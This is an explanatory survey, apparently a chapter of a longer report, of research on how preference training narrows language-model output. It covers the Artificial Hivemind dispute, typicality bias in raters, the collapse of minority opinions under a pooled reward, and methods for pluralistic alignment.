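A developer can also recover variety after training by combining the two models. If the tuned model has reached the tilted distribution, and the mixture gives its log-probabilities a weight of a and the reference model's a weight of 1 − a, then

p_ref(x)^(1−a) · p*(x)^a ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(aλ · r(x))

This is the tilted distribution with a reward strength of aλ. Mixing is therefore equivalent to training with a weaker reward, but the developer can choose the strength after training. For answers A, B and C, a weight of 0.1 on a model trained at λ = 10 gives the λ = 1 column of the table in the first section. The effective number rises from 1.55 to 2.27, and the average reward falls from 0.984 to 0.938. Averaging the two models' parameters, as LoRA scaling does for image generators, only approximates this mixing.

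Such a mixture can do little for an answer that training has nearly eliminated, because multiplying by its tiny probability keeps the result tiny. Sending a fixed share of requests to the reference model guarantees such an answer a minimum frequency. If one request in ten goes there, C makes up at least 1% of the answers regardless of the tuned model's output, but a tenth of users get the quality of a model that never trained on the reward.

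## The dispute over whether language models all answer alike

Repetition by one chat model would matter less if other models gave different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that models from different companies often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. A re-analysis in September 2026 rejected much of its evidence, but some of the effect remained. The dispute also affects how the similarity should be explained, since it isn't obvious why training each model on its own reward should make separate models agree.

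### Evidence that models repeat themselves and one another

Jiang and colleagues compiled Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 real chatbot users' questions that have many good answers. One is a request for a short blurb introducing an invented religion. For their tests, the researchers took samples from the collection and had each model answer each question 50 times. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts.

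When one model answered the same question several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and plotted the 1,250 answers. They saw two clusters, a main one around "time is a river" and a secondary one around "time is a weaver". They also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

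Making the sampling more random did not help much. With min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at the scores that steer training. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Scores from six leading reward models tracked the average human rating less closely on answers that people rated about equally or that divided the raters.

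Part of that drop occurs because the answers being compared differ less in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both have the same standard deviation. The score's correlation with quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality has half that standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the reward model's errors are no larger. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reward models have a special problem with open-ended questions.

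The errors still do harm in training, because a strong tilt toward the reward turns even a small gap in score into a large gap in probability. But different companies' models would drift toward the same answer only if their reward models made the same errors, and these correlations can't show whether they do.

### One river and many small alternatives

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also obtained answers from 43 of the models in the original project, though not the exact set behind the famous plot. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to.

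Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones, and it was not the second most common comparison in either set. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong. It came from a two-dimensional plot of data with hundreds of dimensions, and in the new data the two plotted dimensions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variation.

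The answers show little variety even when the description is corrected. Schaeffer and colleagues put the effective number of metaphors at 6.23, but 132 of their 750 answers listed several metaphors, and most of those lists came from five models. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river and the effective number was 1.86. Two equally common clusters would have scored 2, so by this measure the single-metaphor answers were slightly more concentrated than the original description implied.

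Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the shape matters for the remedy, because prompting can increase the frequency of alternatives that already appear. This is reasonable for the models that list several metaphors in one answer. It is unknown whether the other models could produce the same alternatives, since 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a single-metaphor answer.

The topic of time was also favourable to the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed 12 topics in advance, including love, travel and the Internet, and time produced the least variety within each model.

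### How similar two different ideas look

Any two sensible answers to one question share a subject, a language and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that they express the same idea, even though the figure for unrelated questions is 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore asked how similar two answers to the same question are when they use different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They separated the ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer.

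| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, separated by labels | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs from one model, min-p sampling | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

So a pair can easily pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea, but the original pairs pass it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

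That remainder is larger than it may sound. Let f be the share of the original pairs that express the same idea, and suppose, generously, that every such pair passes 0.8. With the clustering figure,

f + (1 − f) · 0.32 = 0.612

which gives f = 0.43. The labelling figure gives 0.52. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, f must be higher still. A model with two equally common ideas per question would repeat itself half the time, so the critics' own baseline leaves room for a good deal of repetition. The estimate is rough, because the baseline pools many models. Two different ideas from a *single* model may look more alike than that, and f would then be lower.

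The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the count would be about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer. Eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing of the models' answers, and nobody has worked out what a healthy count would be.

### Comparing models with people

Neither project compared the models' answers with people's, and people also use the river image, which goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

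A few weeks later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts came from OpenAssistant, a dataset with chat answers written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers, and each of 23 open-weight models answered it 50 times.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
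| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. This gap held in 12 of the 13 languages and reversed in Basque. The larger gap of 0.200 comes from comparing one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend that comparison by arguing that many users consult the same model but hear from many different people. By these figures, using different models instead of one recovers about half of the missing variety.

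The models wrote four times as much as the people did, and length can affect similarity. To check repeated answers from one model, Davey and colleagues cut every text to 500 characters and counted shared four-character sequences, which needs no embedding. The overlap was 0.268 for a model and 0.130 for people. They did not run this check on the comparison between different models, so a shared chatbot style could explain part of that gap, since volunteers differ in effort, spelling and tone as well as in ideas. But if some volunteers pasted in a chatbot's answers, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

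The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. Each model repeats itself far more than a group of people does, and different models resemble one another somewhat more than different people do. It is still unclear how much of the resemblance between models is in ideas and how much is in style. Newer models still repeat themselves. Across the 15 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

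### How much comes from reward training

In the previous section's before-and-after measurements, much of the diversity loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, at least for some models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, study the question with a simpler task. They tell a model to pick, for example, A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and ask it 200 times. The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, so 0 is perfect.

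Across five such tasks, the error of OLMo-2, an open model, rose at every stage of training:

| Stage | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Here supervised examples account for about 41% of the increase, and training on preferences or rewards accounts for the rest. That split differed between the Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models. Mistral-7B, which had no RLHF according to its public description, still had its error rise from 0.20 to 0.45.

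The error comes from instruction tuning rather than from additional training in general. The base Qwen2.5 model had an error of 0.203. A version trained further on trillions of words of ordinary text and code had an error of 0.168, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540. Jang and colleagues also added different fractions of the instruction tuning to the base model, and the error grew with the fraction they added.

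The earlier paper *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) also found mixed results when it compared stories from three OpenAI models. The first had only instruction tuning and the second added RLHF. Neither produced many recognisable recurring topics, so RLHF by itself was evidently not enough to cause mode collapse. The third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had further tuning for conversation, and it kept returning to the same plots and to characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever kind of author the prompt asked for.

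All this concerns a model repeating itself, which does not necessarily make it resemble other models. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returns 42 in 78% of calls. Five other model families have also collapsed, but mostly onto different numbers, with 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 as their most common answers.

Language models may answer alike because their training data has common sources. Base models learn from overlapping collections of web text, in which comparing time to a river is common. Developers also train their models on the outputs of other developers' models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Olmo 3 Instruct model learned partly from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the Think model from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A small number of examples can also strongly influence what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez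 Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Jiang and colleagues leave open why different models answer alike. One way to find out would be to compare the answers of base models from several families, then repeat the comparison after each stage of their training. If the base models already answer alike, reward training may only be amplifying what they share.

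### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give an account of how that amplification could work. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a reward model fitted to their choices will score typical text higher. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α · log p_ref(x)

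where r_true is the real quality of an answer, p_ref(x) is its probability under the base model and stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^γ · exp(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, equally good answers would keep their original proportions. With it, training raises their probabilities to a power above 1, which favours whatever was already common. Suppose a base model draws on four equally good metaphors:

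| Metaphor | Base model (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 56% | 88% |
| Thief | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| Weaver | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Sculptor | 15% | 8% | 0.7% |

The same calculation shows how separate models could come to give the same answer, as long as they start with the same most likely answer. Suppose two base models each choose the river 40% of the time and otherwise have nothing in common. Their answers are both "river" 16% of the time. After sharpening both at γ = 5, with the other shares as in the table, this rises to 78%, even though neither model had access to the other's output.

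Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, because some of what looks like bias may be good judgement. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised answer is more helpful than a muddled one and probably also more predictable.

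The other problem is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the fit used log-probability per token. If that means the average over the answer's tokens, the effect shrinks as answers get longer. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives γ = 6.7 when applied to the whole answer, but only 1.06 when applied to the average for a 100-token answer. Reaching 6.7 in that case would require a β of 0.001. Some developers use a penalty that weak, so the bias could still matter a lot, but the estimate of α is not enough to establish that it usually does.

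Typicality bias also cannot explain diversity losses at training stages that use no preference data. Mistral's error rose without RLHF, so rater bias could have entered only indirectly, for instance through examples written by another tuned model. Typicality bias is a plausible contributor, but probably not the "fundamental" cause that Zhang and colleagues call it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

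The proposed remedy needs no training. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with the probability of each. The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt. That response is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke, but it contains several when the user asks for a distribution of jokes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt in batches of five. Diversity here is one minus the average embedding similarity, times 100. In a separate study, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

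| Task and measure | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The headline gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares the last column with the first. By the embedding score, asking for a list accounts for 59% to 89% of this gain, even without the probabilities. For jokes, human raters also found that the list alone produced much of the gain, but for poems and stories they saw more benefit from adding the probabilities.

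Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The plain version lowered quality somewhat, mainly in the smaller models. A version that had the model reason step by step before answering avoided this loss and improved quality in the larger models.

An independent test found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list as many answers as possible to questions with many correct ones, and measured how much of the full set they covered. With up to 50 answers, asking for probabilities as well raised Llama 8B's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%. In a second setup, with the instructions in the system prompt, asking for probabilities helped Llama noticeably and GPT-4o hardly at all.

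As the first section explained, the average-similarity score is also a poor way to distinguish a small repertoire from a large one. If a model returned the same five jokes in all six batches, and the five had nothing in common, it would still score 83 out of 100 for diversity. A single user would be happy with the list, but millions of users might all be choosing from the same five jokes.

Rewording the request also has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five variants, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, or asking it to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and twice as many answers could not be classified. The researchers did not measure the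 quality of the answers.

These modest gains are still evidence against two stronger conclusions. Jiang and colleagues inferred from the min-p result that the remedy has to come from training. Karouzos and colleagues switched off their models' step-by-step reasoning, saw no effect, and wrote that inference alone cannot fix the collapse. Each group had tried only one intervention. Min-p was also a poor choice for this test, because the human ratings its own developers collected show no gain in diversity, according to an earlier re-analysis by Schaeffer and others.

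### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution much more accurately than it could sample from it one draw at a time. When they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.03 for describing the distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of asking for a single draw, including worked examples, warnings about the bias and step-by-step reasoning. Asking for a list of example draws in one call did as well as asking for probabilities.

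Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's word probabilities, does not fix the lack of variety. On some tasks the model favoured its top answer by more than 14 nats. A 70–30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum available was 2.

The 0.03 result is not very impressive, because the prompt contained the right percentages and the model only had to repeat them. Public-opinion questions are a better test, since the prompt doesn't give the distribution. On these questions, having the model describe the distribution of answers in one call produced an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for pooling separate answers from simulated respondents. This suggests that the model has some information about the distribution that its individual answers don't show, though that information is far from exact.

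This suggests that the model could list the options with their probabilities, and an ordinary random-number generator could choose among them. A chatbot could hide these steps and still show each user a single joke. The choice would be properly random, but only among the options the model listed.

### Banning the favourites

Telling a model to avoid its most common answer tends to make it overuse another one. When GPT-4o was told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same pattern in character names across 44,782 stories by 20 models. Lists of banned names such as Elara and Elias suppressed those names, but the models then overused others, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half.

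Their own method has the model write the story with placeholders for the characters and then propose several sets of names, each with a probability. A program keeps count of the names used so far and chooses among the sets with weights

stated probability · exp(−λ · how common the names have become)

This is again a tilted distribution, but the reward is for rarity instead of approval. The chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, which is equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to about 250. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the request for several sets, which together cut repetition by 89% on average. Adding the counter brought the total reduction to 95%.

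The counter records what the model has told other users, which a prompt alone cannot do. It works for names because a program can recognise a repeated name. A repeated plot is much harder to detect, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave variety beyond names as an open problem.

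## Minority opinions under a single averaged reward

The training that makes a chatbot dully repeat one metaphor also shapes its answers about politics, religion and raising children, where the rarer answer may be the settled view of a large minority. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's combined comparisons, so optimising strongly for its reward can make the minority's answer almost disappear. Similarly, optimising images for a preference score turned most non-White faces White.

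### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, the one behind the earlier example of two summaries, in which the gap between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is ln 1.5, and the tilt multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of A by 1.5^λ. If A and B are the only possible answers, A's share becomes:

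| A's share, reference model | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

Training at λ = 1 preserves the split among people only if the reference model starts out even. If the reference model already returns A 60% of the time, training counts the majority a second time and A rises to 69%. No single λ preserves the split on every question. Ending at 60–40 requires a λ of 0 if the reference model starts at 60% A, 1 if it starts even, and about 6.4 if it starts at 10%. If it starts at 90%, no positive λ works.

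Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer, and a model trained without a penalty gives that answer every time. They show that the problem would remain even with a perfectly accurate reward model, or with another divergence from the same general family as KL.

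Xiao and colleagues attribute the distortion to the reference model, whose biases pass into the result through the KL penalty. In the table above, however, a large λ distorts the result more than an unbalanced reference model does. At λ = 10, the minority's answer appears less than 2% of the time even when the reference model is perfectly balanced.

### Matching preferences instead of maximising reward

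Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. Training maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x) − log p(x)]

By the same algebra as in the first section, this equals log Z − KL(p ‖ p*), where p*(x) is now proportional to exp(r(x)) alone. The optimum for A and B is therefore 60–40, whatever probabilities the reference model gives them. Developers have no weight to tune, since any weight other than 1 would change the proportions.

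Xiao and colleagues also prove that nothing else would work, at least among bonuses R(p) that depend only on an answer's own probability. At the optimum, r + R(p) + p·R′(p) must have the same value for every answer. Matching requires r = log p plus a constant, so R(p) + p·R′(p) must equal −log p plus a constant. The solutions are

R(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p

and the two extra terms make no difference, because each adds the same total whatever the model does.

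The first version produced gibberish. Perplexity, a measure on which natural text scores low, was about 2,344 for a small OPT model trained this way and about 7 for the same model trained with the usual penalty. The damage to Llama-2-7B was mild, 7.15 against 5.48. The gibberish probably appeared because there are so many meaningless texts, and the reference model was no longer keeping their probability low. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. If every meaningless one scored 20 points below a sensible answer, each would get only two billionths of that answer's probability, but their combined probability would be far higher than the answer's.

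The working version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to texts that resemble natural language and penalises the rest heavily. It lowered the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, reductions of about 30% and 41%. These figures measure closeness to the reward model's preferences and don't establish whether the outputs also came closer to people's actual views.

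Like MARA, preference matching evens out probability across individual texts, but people in a minority care how much probability their opinion gets. Suppose opinion A has nine natural wordings and opinion B has one, and all ten are scored accurately. Each wording of A gets 1.5 times the probability of B's single wording, so A gets 93% in total.

### What the pooled score leaves out

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward with enough data and flexibility ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. With more than two answers, this averaged score is not the same as the share of people who hold each view. The rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that some people love and others hate.

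Suppose a town is debating whether to close its main street to cars. 40% of residents want it closed, 40% want it open, and both camps accept a weekend closure as second best. The remaining 20% want the weekend closure and split evenly on the alternatives. The weekend closure then beats each of the other plans by 60 to 40, and the other two tie with each other:

| Plan | First choice of | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 10 |
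|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 40% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Keep it open | 40% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Close it at weekends | 20% | 42.9% | 96.6% |

The reference model gives each plan a third of its answers. At λ = 10, a model trained on this reward would almost never argue for either of the plans that 80% of the town wants. The compromise may be the right choice for a town council, but it is strange for a resident who asks for arguments about the street to hear it 29 times out of 30. The λ = 1 column is also the target of preference matching, so that method reproduces the results of pairwise contests but can still misstate how many people hold each view.

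Single comparisons also hide how strongly raters feel. If raters split evenly between A and B, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps that detest each other's answer. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild conditions. Many developers discard even more information by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

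### Three kinds of pluralism

What a model ought to do about disagreement depends on its use. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

| Kind | What the model does | On the street question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Covers all reasonable answers in one response or set of responses | Sets out the case for all three plans |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully takes up a given perspective on request | Argues as a shopkeeper or a cyclist would, if asked |
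| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Backs the plans 40%, 40% and 20% of the time |

The first takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable here if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The aims can conflict, because a model that always sets out all three plans cannot also match a survey in which most people name one.

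Sorensen and colleagues argue that alignment training tends to reduce distributional pluralism. A base model learns to predict text, so if 40% of writers on some question argue for closing the street, it predicts best by arguing for closure 40% of the time. Training on preferences has no such tendency, as the arithmetic above shows. They tested this by comparing models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. After alignment, Llama 2 13B's distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and Gemma 7B's distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. GPT-3 changed little on these questions, and on a personality questionnaire its aligned version came closer to people. They advise caution about the GPT-3 results because they could not confirm how OpenAI had trained the two versions.

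The reward may not be the only cause. When the original LLaMA was fine-tuned on the Alpaca examples, its distance from Japanese respondents also rose, from 0.40 to 0.45. Learning from example answers can evidently weaken the match with respondents before any reward is used, just as it reduced variety in stories and summaries.

### How closely models match survey answers

The broadest test so far comes from Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven tasks, including personality questions, film and book preferences, and draws from an imaginary urn. For each question they took the probability of every permitted answer, rescaled these to add up to one, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance) from the true distribution. The results for GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey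 questions from many countries, were:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and task. The exception was Llama on the urn draws, where the tuned version did better than the base version. Sorensen and colleagues write that tuning made the match worse on all tasks, which is true for averages over the three models.

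Two features of the measure favor base models. The first is the rescaling, which ignores the roughly half of their probability that base models put on answers that aren't permitted. The second is that evenly spread guesses score well. If people split 50–30–20 over three options, a model that gives each option a third, without using any information about public opinion, has a divergence of 0.025 (with logarithms to base 2), which is much better than the 0.31 of a model that always picks the most popular option.

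When the researchers showed the models examples of one person's answers and asked for that person's next answer, or gave them similar tasks, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Vagueness can't explain this result, because accuracy counts only the top answer, so spreading probability evenly across the answers gains nothing. Instruction tuning therefore seems to reduce steerable pluralism too, at least when the steering relies on examples.

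Spectrum Tuning proposes a remedy of the same name, which is itself supervised training. The examples come from more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid, and about half the data records individual people's judgements. Each training text describes a task and then gives several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. Because it sees many answers from the same source, it does best by matching its predicted probabilities to how often each answer occurs in that source.

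Spectrum Tuning matched the human or random distribution better than the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. It also put over 90% of the probability on permitted answers. But the tuned models perform about as well as base models on general tests and mostly worse than instruction-tuned ones, and they often miss requirements such as a length of five words. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving one best answer and covering a distribution conflict so much that developers will need separate models for them.

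### How often there is no clear majority

Collapse onto the most popular answer matters more when many people prefer other answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, examined 28,763 question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA and found that the most popular answer had at most 60% support in 56.8% of them. They describe these pairs as having no clear majority, although in some the top answer had between 50% and 60% support. In a subset on health and the environment, the share of such pairs was 41.8%.

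The method estimates a country's answers without survey results. It selects traits relevant to the question, such as age, gender and religion, and forms groups from combinations of them. A language model then writes several perspectives for each group and predicts an answer distribution from each, and a program averages the predictions. The method lowered the Jensen–Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that gives each broad community its own model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.391 when the model was simply asked about a country, 0.355 for Modular Pluralism and 0.268 for the new method.

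Some of that gain may come from averaging itself. Wu and colleagues read the distributions at a temperature of 0.1. If this means that they divided the model's log-probabilities by 0.1 before normalising, an internal estimate of 60–40 would appear as 98–2, and averaging over many estimates would restore variety that the low temperature had removed. Querying the model at temperature 1 would be a simple control. However, they also checked predictions for groups within countries against survey records, and using several perspectives per group reduced the error by 29.9%.

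Although weighting groups by size would better represent the population, giving every group the same weight worked slightly better, apparently because predictions for the larger groups were less accurate. The size weights are also rough, since the method multiplies the shares of separate traits as if age and religion were unrelated. Wu and colleagues also warn that the language model may reproduce stereotypes, and that its filter for implausible groups could exclude real minorities.

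The paper also compares its method with one that fine-tunes a model on real survey answers, which can do better or much worse. With Mistral-7B, fine-tuning scored 0.217 against 0.292 for the paper's method (lower is better), but with Qwen2.5 it scored 0.539.

### One long answer in place of many short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) interpret the loss of variety more favorably in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. In their account, a base model spreads different views across many short answers, some of them useless, while an aligned model combines the useful ones into a single longer answer. The aligned model's samples then look alike because they all cover the same material.

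One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the chat answers were 11 times as long and shared more words with one another (0.36 against 0.17, on a scale where identical word sets score 1). GPT-4 classified most of the base answers as "yes" or "no" and most of the chat answers as presenting both sides. GPT-4 also judged whether each base answer contained information missing from the chat answer. The base answers that did tended to be unhelpful.

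This changes how to interpret the sharp drop in diversity on contested questions in the Olmo 3 Think models, because Karouzos and colleagues measured it by comparing whole answers. By that measure, sixteen copies of a balanced essay would look as collapsed as sixteen copies of a partisan one.

However, this explanation is too strong as a general reply. An answer that presents both sides may not give each its due weight, so a 95–5 split and a 50–50 split may lead to the same essay. The test could also miss the loss of rare views, because a view that appears in 10% of the base model's answers will be absent from all five draws 59% of the time. GPT-4 is also an aligned model, so it may rate unusual content as unhelpful for the same reasons that training removed that content. The explanation doesn't apply when the format allows only one choice, as in the survey tests, or when someone asks for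 one metaphor.

Ordinary chat answers seem to leave out many perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) tested how well single answers covered lists of five or more perspectives on everyday moral situations. Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, scored an average of 16.6 out of 100 when the prompt did not ask for several perspectives and 27.2 when it did. Larger models may do better, but a longer answer that mentions two sides can still be incomplete.

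A direct test would sample hundreds of base-model answers to each question and have people from different groups list the positions in those answers. The same people could then check whether the aligned model's answer states each position in a way its supporters would accept.

### When answers in proportion are a bad idea

If 20% of a population falsely believes that a vaccine causes a certain disease, a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat that claim to one user in five. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their roadmap and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. Xiao and colleagues likewise want preference matching only where no single answer is correct. A health agency may still want to know how many people hold the false belief, and a model could report that figure while stating the medical facts correctly every time.

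Someone must also choose the population whose judgements define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates this population, which may be everyone, one country or one subgroup, from the kind of pluralism. A model that matches US opinion on gun ownership will not match Japanese opinion, and for many open-ended questions nobody has surveyed any population.

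Even where proportional answers are legitimate, each user usually sees only one. If people split 60–40 between views A and B, a distributional model tells 60 users in 100 only about A and the other 40 only about B, and none of them learns that people disagree. A user who asks three times has a 72% chance of getting contradictory advice. For metaphors and story plots, this random variation does no harm and keeps the culture varied. On a moral or political question, an answer that sets out both views and says roughly how much support each has would serve the user better. Overton pluralism can create false balance, however, if the model gives a fringe view as much room as a common one.

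### Rewards that keep more than one view

Suppose again that 60% of people want A and 40% want B, that both groups care equally, and that the reference model starts even. If training reached its optimum, the main proposals would return quite different answers:

| Method | Answers | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, λ = 10 | 98% A, 2% B | None |
| Preference matching | 60% A, 40% B | A way to exclude gibberish |
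| Nash learning | 100% A | A model of pairwise preferences |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% A, 50% B | Rewards for separate groups |
| Calibrated set of rewards | 60% A, 40% B | Several ratings per pair, one model per reward |
| Overton-style training | A and B in each answer | A list of perspectives for each training question |

Nash learning is a fairer way to pick a winner than a single score, but it doesn't protect minority opinions. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model mixes the three. But if one answer beats every other, the model gives it all the probability, even if it wins each comparison by only 51 to 49.

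MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others introduced in 2024, trains the model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Average reward would favour A every time, but under the max-min rule each group gets its preferred answer half the time, even if B's supporters are only 1% of the population. If a compromise gave both groups 0.6 of the value of their favourite answer, the model would return only the compromise, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 each group gets from an even split.

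MaxMin-RLHF also depends on having the right groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object that people who share every recorded trait often disagree, that preferences change with context, and that small groups supply too little data. Wu and colleagues also count the method's need for curated data from each community as a drawback.

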